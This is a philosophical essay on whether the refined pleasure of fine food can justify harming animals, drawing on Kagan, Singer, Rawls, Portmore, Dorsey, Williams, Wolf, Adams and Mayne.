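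A unitarian can reply that our richer mental lives already mean we can lose more. A broken ankle may end a dancer's career as well as hurt her, so it can harm her more than a similar break harms a rabbit. Kagan needs the further claim that the same amount of harm matters less when it happens to the rabbit. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, by van der Deijl and a co-author, rejects two of his premises, that moral standing ultimately rests on agency and that unitarianism asks too much of us. If a being has moral standing because it can suffer, it is hard to see why its ability to plan should make its headache matter more.

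If Kagan is right, whether flavour justifies eating meat depends on how steep the hierarchy is, but he assigns no weights to its levels. Purely as an illustration, he places the most intelligent animals, such as great apes and dolphins, below people, followed by dogs and pigs, then cows and rabbits, then fish and most birds, and finally insects.

If each level counted half as much as the one above, a chicken would count for a sixteenth as much as a person. That would justify a chicken dinner only on assumptions close to those that most favour the diner. If disabling pain is ten times as bad as those assumptions imply, the break-even weight is a ninetieth, and each level would have to count for a little less than a third of the one above. A great ape's agony would then matter less than a third as much as the same agony in a person, and a pig's about a tenth as much. On the assumptions most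 favourable to the chicken, each level would have to count for roughly an eighth of the one above, and a pig for about one seventy-second as much as a person.

Kagan's levels also cause trouble for the diner. He puts pigs with dogs, so a weight low enough to excuse ordinary bacon would also apply to Fred's puppies. He puts squid on the top animal level, with the apes, which makes eating calamari harder to justify. These placements are only illustrative, and Kagan says he knows too little about animals' capacities to insist on them. But it would be surprising if the correct levels matched what people like to eat.

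Status could also affect which rights a being has, rather than how much its interests count. Kagan considers a view of this kind, which he calls restricted deontology, and thinks it possible but probably too crude. It is much like Nozick's "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Neither view would help the diner much if an animal's pain still counted in full.

Kagan worries that readers will take his hierarchy as an excuse. He calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that nothing he argues could justify it. But he admits that he doesn't argue for this in his book, because he thinks we first need a detailed theory of how much each animal counts. So Kagan shows that someone can rank people above animals and still condemn factory farming, but he doesn't refute a diner who chooses to rank animals even lower.

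### Human beings with similar capacities

A diner who gives a pig's pain much less weight because of the pig's lesser capacities has to explain what this implies for people. Some people have cognitive impairments so severe that they will never reason or plan better than a pig. If a pig's capacities make its pain count for a tenth as much as ours, it seems these people's pain should count for a tenth as much too. Hardly anyone believes this, or thinks a good dinner could excuse hurting them.

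*Some Animals Are More Equal than Others* restates Singer's dilemma. If we set humans above animals because of a demanding property, such as reason, language or a moral sense, some humans will lack it. If we choose a property basic enough for every human to have, some animals will have it too.

One reply is that a baby will be able to reason later. Singer answers with the example of Prince Charles, who for decades was a potential king but had only the rights of a prince. The reply also doesn't apply to people with permanent impairments.

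Kagan therefore appeals to what he calls modal personhood, meaning that someone could have been a person in the full sense, even if she no longer can be. He thinks this gives a severely impaired human being a higher status than an animal with the same abilities, though still perhaps a lower one than ours. Lacking abilities she might have had does seem a misfortune for her, while a pig hasn't missed out on anything by being unable to read. But it is less clear why a misfortune should make her pain count for more. Kagan also imagines a vitamin that turns a golden retriever into a person who writes poetry. If it existed, any retriever that had not taken it could have been a person too, so he would have to explain which possibilities count toward a higher status.

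His other, more practical suggestion is that moral rules should suit people as they are, with their limited knowledge and patience. We are bad at judging individuals' mental capacities, so the best rules might give ordinary human status to everyone except in the most extreme and unmistakable cases. This would protect most impaired people, but partly because we can't measure their capacities reliably, which seems the wrong reason not to hurt them.

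Many people appeal instead to loyalty, saying that we owe more to members of our own species, as we owe more to our families. Loyalty can justify helping some before others more easily than it can justify harming anyone. A father may put his sick daughter before his friend, but he may not break a stranger's arm to get her a nicer lunch. If being human works like being family, it might explain why we should rescue a child before a dog, but not why we may put a pig through months of suffering for a slightly better dinner.

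A defender of meat could hold that all human beings have full status just because they are human, and that capacities matter only for ranking other animals. This view is consistent and protects everyone he wants to protect. But he can no longer say that a pig counts for less than a human being because it can't reason, since he thinks the same inability doesn't lower a human being's status. He has to treat being human as important in itself, which is what Singer asked him to justify.

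Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, which Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. If status rises with intelligence, a brilliant woman's headache might matter slightly more than her neighbour's. Kagan replies that such differences are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly. He adds that people could probably use only about half a dozen levels of status without making too many mistakes, so all ordinary adults would share one level. His hierarchy therefore gives a gourmet no priority over someone who eats plain food.

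### Perfectionism in Rawls and Hurka

Perfectionism, the view that human excellence is good in itself and should be promoted, might give the gourmet that priority. A perfectionist can accept a principle that sounds like Singer's. Rawls cites Hastings Rashdall, who argued in 1907 that each person's good should count as much as the like good of anyone else, but that we need standards of excellence to decide when two goods are alike. On this view, an hour of Bach and an hour of bingo may not be equal goods, even if people enjoy them equally.

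Rawls distinguishes two forms of perfectionism in *A Theory of Justice*. In the strict form, the only principle is that a society should arrange its institutions to produce as much excellence as possible in art, science and culture. In the moderate form, excellence is one aim among several, and people have to use judgement to balance them.

Moderate perfectionists can disagree widely about that balance. One perfectionist might think that ancient Greek philosophy and art justified slavery, assuming the Greeks could not have produced them without it. Another might only want to spend some money on culture even when spending it elsewhere would make many people a little happier. Rawls describes a version in which culture takes priority over lesser pleasures but gives way to poorer people's basic needs.

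People associate the most extreme claim with Nietzsche, whom Rawls quotes as urging us to live "for the good of the rarest and most valuable specimens". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) calls this the "superman" version. It gives absolute weight to what people like Socrates and Goethe can achieve, and no weight to everyone else. Scholars dispute whether Nietzsche held such a theory. Thomas Hurka, a leading defender of perfectionism, reads him as giving everyone the goal of perfecting the best individuals, but *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) argues that the texts don't support this reading.

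Rawls's objection relies on a thought experiment he calls the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. They know that they may have religious, moral or cultural aims, but not which ones. If they agreed to maximise excellence, they might turn out to be people whose freedom would be restricted to achieve it. Rawls thinks they would avoid that risk by choosing equal liberty for everyone.

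He also doubts that a perfectionist can rely on diminishing returns to keep things fairly equal. Money usually does less for someone who already has plenty, so a utilitarian has some reason to spread it around. But a very talented person may keep producing more excellence with every extra resource, so the greatest total might require very unequal rights.

None of this depends on all achievements being equally good. Rawls says that we can obviously compare their value, and he denies only that a society should use such comparisons to decide what people are entitled to. He wouldn't let the state make people pay for opera and get nothing in return on the ground that opera is intrinsically valuable, though citizens could agree to fund it together. He also concedes that moderate perfectionism is hard to argue against.

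Hurka's own version is less alarming than the one he finds in Nietzsche. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the view in his 1993 book is that each of us should promote the greatest development of all human beings, giving other people's development the same weight as our own. Such a theory could still, in principle, require us to sacrifice people with little potential for the sake of those with a great deal. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, accepts that some perfectionists have been hostile to equality or liberty but points out that others have favoured both. Much depends on what they count as excellent. If directing one's own life is an excellence, for example, forcing someone to serve a great artist destroys some of what a perfectionist values. A perfectionist can also add a separate rule against sacrificing people, but that protection would not come from the value of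 excellence.

### Haute cuisine

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), the philosopher Thomas Nagel says that no acceptable egalitarianism would let haute cuisine, haute couture and exquisite houses disappear "just because not everyone can have them". But he is rejecting one particular reason for giving up haute cuisine, that only some people can enjoy it. Critics of foie gras object to how the ducks are treated, and would object just as much if everyone could eat it.

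A strict perfectionist would have no direct reason to care about the duck's pain, because it isn't a loss of human excellence. The pain would matter only if it made the cook callous or spoiled the liver. If Dumas was right that suffocating ortolans in vinegar improved the flesh, a strict perfectionist who counted cookery among the arts would have a reason to suffocate them. But he would have no direct reason to care about a kitchen porter's pain either. He would care about whether the porter could have achieved something, and how that compares with what the chef achieves. So a diner who uses strict perfectionism to dismiss the duck's pain can't also use it to object directly to the porter's.

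The moderate version that Rawls describes is much more humane, and it may appeal to a diner because it would allow a city to keep a great restaurant open even when the money could have bought everyone a slightly better lunch. But it puts basic needs before culture. Rawls has human needs in mind, though walking without pain seems to be a basic need for a chicken too. If this version is extended to animals, most intensive farming is wrong, however good the cooking.

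The diner could try to give excellence more weight. Perfectionists disagree about whether a step from 99 to 100 on a scale of achievement is worth more than a step from 9 to 10. Suppose a foundation can pay either for a famous chef to spend a year perfecting one sauce or for a thousand people to learn to cook a decent supper. The lessons are almost certainly the better choice if equal steps have equal value, but the sauce might be if the highest steps count for vastly more.

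Derek Parfit considered an even stronger view, that losing one of the best things in life makes things worse even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. He saw that it was open to counterexamples, because some other things are nearly as good as the best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, seeing a Picasso might be better than seeing a Braque, but not infinitely better. Similarly, even if a great duck dish is among the best things in life, the best dish without meat is surely close behind it. A multiplier large enough to make that small difference outweigh months of suffering would be hard to believe.

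It would also have unwelcome results for people who like plain food. If only refined pleasure can justify harming an animal, a diner may eat duck from a tasting menu, but a traveller may not eat a burger at a motorway service station. A law based on this principle would mostly leave expensive restaurants alone and take meat away from people who can't afford them, although a poor family may also cook superbly. Rawls warns that judgements of excellence are open to "subtle aesthetic preferences and personal feelings of propriety", and his warning would apply to a committee of gourmets deciding which meals were worth an animal's life.

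### The people who do the slaughtering

Meat production harms people as well as animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vegetarianism says that slaughterhouses operate at high speed and put their workers at risk of injury and death. It calls the work exploitative and says that class, gender and race affect who does it. A small number of people suffer most of the harm, while everyone who eats the meat shares the benefits.

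The coronavirus pandemic made that pattern clear. In the spring of 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 16,233 cases and 86 deaths among workers at 239 meat and poultry plants. Of the infected workers whose race or ethnicity it knew, 87% belonged to minorities. These figures show that the risks of producing cheap meat fell heavily on people with relatively little power, though not that slaughtering animals is more dangerous than other crowded factory work.

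Suppose Rosa has boned ducks on a fast, cold production line for six years and can no longer grip a cup properly with her right hand. Her plant supplies a restaurant celebrated for its duck with cherries. She has never eaten there and doesn't want to. A regular customer defends the dish by saying that a duck can't experience anything as valuable as what he experiences there.

If he means that a being's pain matters less because it doesn't appreciate fine food, his argument applies to Rosa's hand as well. He will surely reply that Rosa loves her family, follows the news and has plans for her retirement, so her life is worth far more than a duck's even if she doesn't appreciate fine food. He is right, but he has changed his argument, because he now ranks the duck below Rosa on the sort of grounds Kagan suggests rather than on refinement.

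He might mean instead that refinement makes his own pleasure more valuable, without making anyone else's pain matter less. Then his pleasure should also count for more when weighed against Rosa's injury. If refinement makes his dinner ten times as valuable as an ordinary one, the dinner can justify up to ten times as much harm, and the argument so far doesn't restrict who may be harmed.

Unlike the duck, Rosa agreed to the work and is paid for it. We let ballet dancers ruin their feet for art because they choose to. Rosa's choice may be less free than a dancer's, particularly if hers is the only large employer in town. Her employer could also slow the line and rotate the tasks. But her consent still counts for something. If the customer relies on it to excuse what happens to her, he is no longer claiming that the excellence of the duck with cherries justifies it.

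We can test this by removing the consent. Suppose that nobody will work in slaughterhouses any more, and that the government proposes to save the nation's cuisine by conscripting people who left school early and have no interest in the arts. The work would be no harder than Rosa's. Nearly everyone would reject the proposal, including people who think the cuisine is one of the country's great achievements, even if the government chose only people with little prospect of achieving anything else. The ducks are already made to serve the cuisine without their consent.

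The customer can still say that people have rights no cuisine could override, and that ducks don't. Rawls would agree about people. He bases equality on moral personality, which means having a coherent set of aims and the capacity for a sense of justice. Everyone who meets that standard has the same basic rights, whatever their talents or tastes. Ducks don't meet it, and they can't take part in the original position, so Rawls's objection to perfectionism protects Rosa but not the ducks.

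So the customer can consistently hold that refined pleasure justifies harming ducks but not Rosa. Suppose, though, that Rosa has a brother so severely impaired that he has never made a plan or understood a rule. The customer will want to protect him as fully as he protects Rosa, but he can't appeal to a sense of justice that the brother lacks. He needs some other ground for the brother's rights, and if that ground is the capacity to suffer, ducks have it too.

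## Whether an aesthetic reason can defeat a moral one

The customer who loves duck with cherries has been trying to show that eating it is morally permissible. He could instead admit that eating it is wrong, but say that a dish this good gives him sufficient reason to eat it anyway.

People who think aesthetic reasons can defeat moral ones often fail to distinguish the claim that aesthetic value makes an act permissible from the claim that it justifies an act that is still wrong.

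In *Morality and Practical Reasons*, Portmore describes a professor who has promised to meet a student about an exam grade. The professor then hears of a free trip round the world on a luxury yacht, something he has always dreamed of, but to claim it he must drive to the city at once, and he can't reach the student. He goes, and afterwards he apologises, makes it up to her and reschedules. Portmore thinks the trip makes it morally permissible to miss the appointment. Someone else might say that the professor wronged his student but had good enough reason to do it. They would agree that he had good enough reason to go, but disagree about whether he should feel guilty and whether she may resent him.

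If the duck is like the yacht on Portmore's account, the customer can tell a critic that she is mistaken about morality. Otherwise, he has to accept her moral criticism but deny that it settles what he should order. Both defences require the flavour to be a good enough reason for what happens to the duck, so he can't avoid weighing the two by switching defences.

### Whether anyone ought to eat a great dish

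Whiting, in *Aesthetic Reasons and the Demands They (Do Not) Make*, distinguishes reasons that merely justify a response from reasons that also demand it. He argues that aesthetic reasons never demand feelings but sometimes demand actions. If he is right, aesthetic reasons may still be weaker than moral ones, but not because they never demand anything.

His argument about feelings starts with the front of a house, where every brick, doorframe and pane of glass has aesthetic qualities, as does every combination of them. If we had to respond to each quality with a matching feeling, anyone who looked at the house would have to feel innumerable things, which is impossible. Assuming that we can't be obliged to do the impossible, he concludes that we may feel delight or dismay at these qualities but don't have to. He adds that we don't criticise others or ourselves for lacking most of these feelings.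 By the same reasoning, nobody has a duty to be delighted by the crisp fat on a lamb chop.

Actions are different because they can preserve things. If washing a cushion keeps its colours bright, Whiting thinks we have a reason that demands washing it, because we generally have such reasons to preserve what is valuable. Other reasons may still outweigh it, including the effort or expense of washing. He is less definite about actions that add value. Slices of radish might make a plate of tacos more vibrant, but perhaps that only justifies adding them and doesn't demand it.

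Philosophers dispute this, partly because they use "obligation" differently. Whiting means only what a person ought to do as far as aesthetic reasons go, without implying guilt or a duty owed to anyone. Some philosophers mean something stronger. Others disagree about the reasons themselves. Caj Strandberg has suggested that aesthetic reasons for acting only justify, while Dominic Lopes seems to think they always count towards what a person ought to do.

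Suppose Ruth declines the best roast lamb in the country out of concern for the lamb. If Strandberg is right, she has made no mistake of any kind. If Lopes is right, she may have done what she aesthetically ought not to do, but he allows that a decisive aesthetic reason may not be decisive once all other reasons are considered. On Whiting's view, it matters whether she has let something valuable perish. Eating a dish destroys it, so a demand to preserve that plate of lamb would, if anything, require her not to eat it. The recipe and the cook's skill could perish if everyone refused, which gives people some reason to keep them alive, but Ruth's one dinner will hardly affect whether they survive.

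A friend might still tell Ruth, "You have to try the lamb." Whiting accepts that a remark like "You have to look at the magnolia while it's still in bloom" can express a real aesthetic demand, because looking is an action. Tasting is an action too, so perhaps Ruth faces the same sort of demand to try the lamb. But looking at a magnolia, unlike eating lamb, does no harm.

### Permission without obligation

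The flavour of lamb might strongly justify eating it, even though a person is free to ignore that reason. Portmore argues that a reason can justify an act without requiring it.

He imagines Fiona at her computer, about to transfer her savings for the down payment on a house. She could click a different button to send the money to Oxfam instead, which may save the lives of people in great need. Most of us think she may buy the house. Now suppose a rich woman has promised to give Oxfam the same sum if Fiona clicks the Oxfam button, so that Fiona's savings would still go to the house. Then Fiona must click it. So the strangers' need does have requiring force, and their need is just as great when helping them would mean giving up the house. Her own interest in the house must be what stops their need from creating an obligation in the first case. But that interest doesn't oblige her to buy the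 house, since she may also give the money away, and we would admire her if she did.

Portmore concludes that every non-moral reason has some moral justifying force and no moral requiring force. Fiona's house and the professor's yacht are matters of self-interest, but his conclusion would cover aesthetic reasons too, and a small case supports this. A painter ignores a call from a lonely friend because the evening light on the river is exactly right and will last ten minutes. We would think worse of him if he had ignored it to stare at the wall. The painting seems to make it permissible to let the phone ring, though answering wouldn't have been wrong either.

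Shelly Kagan has objected that if Fiona's interest is strong enough to defeat the claims of people in need, it ought to make giving the money away irrational. The defender of meat faces a similar objection, because if the flavour of lamb is good enough to defeat the moral reason against eating it, Ruth seems foolish to refuse. Portmore replies that the reasons on each side may exactly balance, which leaves both choices reasonable. He admits that this looks implausible as a general rule. If Oxfam began giving its volunteers a delicious cookie, the cookie ought to tip an exact balance towards volunteering, yet it would still be reasonable for him to stay at home and work on his book. But he points out that anybody who thinks we often have several reasonable ways to spend an afternoon has the same problem. An alternative is to say that reasons like Fiona's interest and the flavour of lamb have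 little requiring force, moral or otherwise. Ruth then isn't foolish to refuse the lamb, even if eating it is permissible.

### Whether moral requirements always win

If Portmore has described the professor's yacht case correctly, it shows that moral reasons can be defeated. Overridingness, however, is a claim about moral requirements, which are what morality demands after we have counted everything that bears on permissibility, including the yacht. Portmore defends overridingness under the name "moral rationalism", with an argument about blame.

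1. If morality requires someone to do something, she deserves blame if she freely and knowingly fails to do it.
2. Nobody deserves blame for doing what she had sufficient reason to do.
3. So nobody ever has sufficient reason to do what morality forbids.

The second premise draws on an ordinary exchange in which I step on your toe, you demand an explanation, and I can answer you by showing that I had good enough reason to do it. Portmore also thinks overridingness fits the way people deliberate, and one of his examples is meat. If he concluded that morality required him to stop eating it, he would consider the question of whether he ought to stop settled, without going on to consider how good lamb tastes.

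Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, tries to put the burden of proof on people who think moral requirements always override other reasons. For the 1946 film *Blue Skies*, Fred Astaire recorded a dance to "Puttin' on the Ritz" after what he called "five weeks of backbreaking physical work". He meant it to be his last and greatest performance. Dorsey is confident that the performance was justified even if the work led Astaire to neglect his family or people in need, and even if this was morally wrong. He thinks he can say so without first settling whether it was wrong. He makes an exception for "truly awful" cases, such as Astaire committing murder or breaking a rival dancer's ankles.

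In another of Dorsey's examples, Andrea goes to a distant college although her parents are grieving for her younger sibling and badly need her at home, where she could study with equally good prospects. Dorsey thinks she has a strong moral reason to stay, but that the importance she attaches to leaving justifies her in going. The chance to do something outstanding might likewise give a person sufficient reason to act immorally, whether or not it would make her happier.

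For the sake of discussion, Dorsey accepts the second premise of the argument about blame, but he attacks the first. Blame may belong to people who act without sufficient reason, which immoral people usually but not always do. Michael Slote suggested that we might admire Churchill for firebombing German civilians out of determination to destroy Nazism, while still thinking it was wrong. Dorsey blames Churchill, but he thinks that to answer Slote he has to cite the dead civilians and how little the raids achieved, and can't just appeal to the meaning of "wrong". That seems right, so the first premise needs further defence.

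It is less clear that the Astaire example refutes overridingness. We feel sure he is justified partly because we picture a tired man who misses some family dinners, and a defender of overridingness can say that a great dance makes that much neglect morally permissible. Dorsey finds it hard to believe that a dance's merit has any moral weight, but he calls this a blunt intuition, and the example of the painter by the river counts against it. He also concedes that his opponents can always reclassify a justified wrong as not wrong. The two sides could therefore agree on everything people ought to do and still disagree about which of those acts are immoral.

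The duck eater therefore gains less than he might expect if Dorsey is right that moral reasons don't always override other reasons. Some wrongs would then be justified, probably including some done for beauty, but he would still have to show that his is one of them. Astaire's example can't help him do that if months of pain in a shed are comparable to the broken ankles.

### Gauguin

Philosophers usually discuss a darker example than Astaire's. In "Moral Luck", first published in 1976, Bernard Williams imagines a painter he calls Gauguin, loosely based on the real one. He feels the claims of his wife and children and knows that they will suffer if he goes. He leaves them for Tahiti because he thinks it is the only place where he can become the painter he might be.

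In Williams's example, Gauguin leaves his family to paint without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thinks only success could justify this choice, so any justification has to come afterwards. If Gauguin paints badly, he has wrecked other people's lives for nothing. If an accident on the voyage stops him from ever painting, his choice is never justified, but it doesn't follow that he was wrong about his talent. Williams adds that even if Gauguin succeeds, he may be unable to give his family a justification they ought to accept.

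It would be odd to say that the paintings made his leaving morally permissible, because his wife would then have had to wait years to learn whether he had wronged her, and the answer would have depended on how well he painted. The case better fits the idea that he did something morally wrong but was justified. His family can still complain that he wronged them, while we can still think it would have been a terrible loss if he had stayed at the bank.

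But we can be glad of the paintings without thinking that he was justified in leaving. Plenty of people exist only because a war brought their parents together, and they can be glad to be alive without thinking anyone had sufficient reason to start the war. Someone who accepts overridingness can likewise say that the painter should not have gone to Tahiti and that we are lucky he did. I don't think the example refutes overridingness, though many people who look at the paintings will find it hard to wish he had done his duty.

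### Wolf on duck pâté

Susan Wolf, who discusses gourmet cooking directly, is a more natural ally for defenders of fine food. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) describes a person whose every action is as morally good as possible, and is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are like that. Such a person might be a Loving Saint, who finds happiness in helping others, or a Rational Saint, who wants what the rest of us want but gives it up from duty. Either would help the hungry and the sick during the hours that other people spend reading novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand. Wolf finds such a life "strangely barren". She also wonders whether a Loving Saint who happily gives up his hot fudge sundae ever really loved it.

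Wolf then turns to cooking, and her example happens to be a duck pâté baked in pastry. She can think of no plausible argument that would justify spending so much human effort on it when that effort could do good elsewhere. If anything justifies haute cuisine, she says, it must be a decision not to test every activity against the good we could have done instead. A moral saint would never make that decision, but Wolf thinks the rest of us may. She counts the feats of the head chef at Lutèce, a celebrated New York restaurant, among the accomplishments we are right to admire.

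Wolf's puzzle concerns how the chef spends his time, not the duck's interests. If he replaced the duck with mushrooms and took just as long over the pastry, the puzzle would remain, because he could still have spent those hours at a soup kitchen, but there would be no objection on the duck's behalf. If he instead served plain roast duck and spent the hours he saved at the soup kitchen, he would meet the saint's objection about wasted effort but do nothing for the duck. Dorsey mentions a food lover who buys foie gras, and there too the possible objection is about the money rather than the bird.

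So her passage supports a permission to do less good than we could, but a defender of meat needs a permission to do harm. Ordinary morality treats these very differently. In Portmore's example, a parent who can save only one of two drowning people may save her daughter and let a stranger die, but she may not kill a stranger because her daughter needs a new heart. The daughter's life matters equally in both cases, yet it doesn't come close to justifying the killing. If even a child's life can justify letting someone die without justifying killing, we can't assume that a pâté good enough to excuse not volunteering is good enough to excuse killing.

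A defender might reply that the special rule against harming protects only people. If we may spend money on ourselves that could have rescued ducks, and harming a duck is no worse than failing to rescue one, perhaps we may also harm ducks for our own enjoyment. This would follow only for enjoyments that excuse a failure to rescue. Suppose Ruth likes both the duck and the mushroom pie on a menu, the duck slightly more, and choosing the pie would spare a duck weeks of pain. Her case is much closer to Fiona's when the house is already paid for than when Fiona must give it up. Even someone who sees no moral difference between harming and failing to help should hesitate to say that Ruth may order whichever dish she likes.

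Wolf also says explicitly that beauty can't replace morality in governing a life. She compares the moral saint with the pure aesthete, who subordinates everything to aesthetic value, and says that living up to the aesthete's ideal would be "straightforwardly immoral". In the same discussion she says that a passion for caviar is not immoral, though she doesn't mention the sturgeon it comes from. Her point is that someone can fall short of sainthood without being bad, and can be "perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral".

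It is harder to say whether she accepts overridingness. She denies that our values form a hierarchy with morality at the top. She describes a "point of view of individual perfection", from which we ask what sort of person it would be good to be, and she thinks neither this nor the moral point of view conclusively settles how to live. Dorsey associates her with the view that flouting one's obligations may occasionally be praiseworthy. Yet the characters she admires mostly have high moral standards, and she concludes that a plausible moral theory must make room for supererogation, which means good deeds beyond what duty requires. She wouldn't need that conclusion if she thought we could ignore our duties when something more interesting came up. Near the end she does allow that our answers about how to live may diverge from those of any moral theory we accept, which leaves some room for an aesthetic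 reason to defeat a moral one, but she doesn't argue that this could justify eating meat.

### Adams on saints

In *Saints*, a reply to Wolf, Robert Adams (1984) reads her in the more cautious way. He distinguishes obeying morality's requirements perfectly from being devoted to morality above everything else, and he agrees with her that such devotion is a bad ideal. But he doesn't see how her arguments make it any less desirable to obey moral requirements, unless morality requires every good deed we could do, as it does on a strict form of utilitarianism.

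Adams also thinks Wolf has misdescribed saints. She assumes that a morally perfect person would make each action as good as possible, which he calls "a fundamental error". We don't usually think less of a good woman because she took a nap when she might have spent the half hour examining her conscience. Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and theologian, kept a piano at his mission in Africa and played it even before he realised that this would help him to raise money. He could probably have spent the time on something morally worthier, but nobody denies that he was a saint because of it. The saints Adams has in mind, such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, were eccentric and often joyful, and they offended too many people to have cared only about being nice.

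Adams gives a religious explanation for this. Wolf's saint faces endless needs with limited means and so never has an hour to spare, whereas a religious saint trusts in a goodness greater than any need. Adams conceives of God as loving beauty as well as giving moral commands, so complete devotion to God could take the form of composing or painting. Adams sees no reason why Bach couldn't have been a saint. A reader without religious belief can't accept this explanation but can accept the point about naps and pianos, which doesn't depend on theology.

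On Adams's view, a saint could presumably spend time on elaborate cooking, but this doesn't permit her to use an ingredient that it would otherwise be wrong to use. If the creator he describes takes an interest in ducks as well as in cooking, cooking a duck is no easier to justify.

Adams admires the painter Edvard Munch's work but doubts that a saint would have produced most of it. He wouldn't want to have the kind of unhappiness Munch expressed, or wish it on anyone he cared about. He concludes that we should leave room for appreciating some things that we ought not to desire. A museum visitor can appreciate Gauguin's Tahitian paintings in this way, and a former meat eater can think her grandfather's smoked eel was one of the finest things she ever ate without intending to make it.

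### An ordinary dinner beside Gauguin

Suppose Williams's painter was justified in leaving his family. This is believable partly because he faces the choice only once. The example of the professor's yacht is persuasive for the same reason, since the trip is a lifelong dream and the offer is about to expire. We would think much less of the professor if he missed appointments three times a week for short trips on the river. Most people who eat meat do so several times a week, and they can't describe each dinner as the chance of a lifetime. A person might claim this for one meal, perhaps at a restaurant that is about to close, but the claim would cover only that meal.

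The painter also makes something, and he may fail. He bets his life and other people's on a talent he can't be sure he has. Diners consume what somebody else has made, and they know more or less what they will get when they order the duck. Appreciating a dish can take skill, but a museum visitor who appreciates a Gauguin hasn't achieved what Gauguin did, and it would be strange for the visitor to claim Gauguin's excuse.

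Cooks can make a better case than diners that aesthetic value justifies using meat. Suppose a chef uses two hundred ducks over a year to invent a dish that changes how people cook, and couldn't have done it with anything else. If great art ever justifies a serious wrong, it might do so here, especially for somebody who thinks harming a duck is a much smaller wrong than deserting a child, as Gauguin did to paint. But this argument supports inventing the dish more than it supports continuing to serve it. Once Gauguin had painted his pictures, millions of people could see them without anyone else losing a father, whereas every plate of the chef's dish needs more duck. By the thousandth plate, the invention is long past, and using another bird produces only a very good dinner.

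Williams's painter believes that he can't do his work at home, and we would have less sympathy for him if he could have painted nearly as well there. A diner's excuse likewise depends on how much better the meat is than the best substitute. In the blind tests, this difference was small for several kinds of meat. Someone who has found nothing close to the duck has a better case than someone who would have enjoyed the risotto nearly as much, but only for eating that one dish.

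The comparison is unfair to the diner in one respect, because a single chicken dinner may involve a much smaller wrong than Gauguin's abandoning a family who loved and depended on him. A smaller wrong needs less to justify it. But the good is smaller too, half an hour of slightly nicer food instead of a body of great painting, and nothing in Williams's example suggests that the good shrinks less than the wrong does.

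### People who judge meat wrong and eat it anyway

Some people seem to live as though flavour defeated morality. They say that eating meat is wrong but keep eating it, like the students who told Lomasky that they liked meat too much to give it up. Mayne (2018), in *a meaty problem*, calls them conflicted carnivores. She is most interested in the fact that many of them feel little or no guilt.

One could take this as evidence for Dorsey's view. Portmore holds that guilt is the fitting response to knowingly doing wrong without an excuse. People who believe they are doing wrong but feel no guilt might therefore sense that they have sufficient reason for what they do.

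Mayne isn't convinced that weakness of will is the explanation, because the same people mostly don't steal or lie, even when they would gain by it. Following the philosopher Shaun Nichols, she argues that moral motivation needs an emotional response as well as a rule. Conflicted carnivores have the rule, but their society treats meat as normal, so breaking the rule doesn't feel like doing wrong. People find it easier to treat something as deeply immoral if they expect few others to do it, and easier to avoid it if they expect others to disapprove, but someone who eats a ham sandwich at work expects neither.

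She points out that people once burned cats as entertainment, and that whale meat, a delicacy in Japan, repels many Australians. She sees the same gap between belief and conduct in people who deplore sweatshops but buy clothes made in them, which nobody would explain by the beauty of the clothes. She regards her theory as testable, and it draws on existing research about norms and emotions, most of it from English-speaking countries. The theory still allows for ordinary weakness of will in particular people, some of whom surely do feel guilty after eating meat.

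If Mayne is right, the absence of guilt is weak evidence that flavour justifies anything. The people who enjoyed watching cats burn presumably felt no guilt either. Her explanation also suggests a test for a particular diner. If he thinks that only a superb dish could make up for the wrong, he ought to feel worse about a dry chicken sandwich from a petrol station than about the duck with cherries. If he feels equally untroubled by both, the quality of the cooking probably doesn't explain his lack of guilt.
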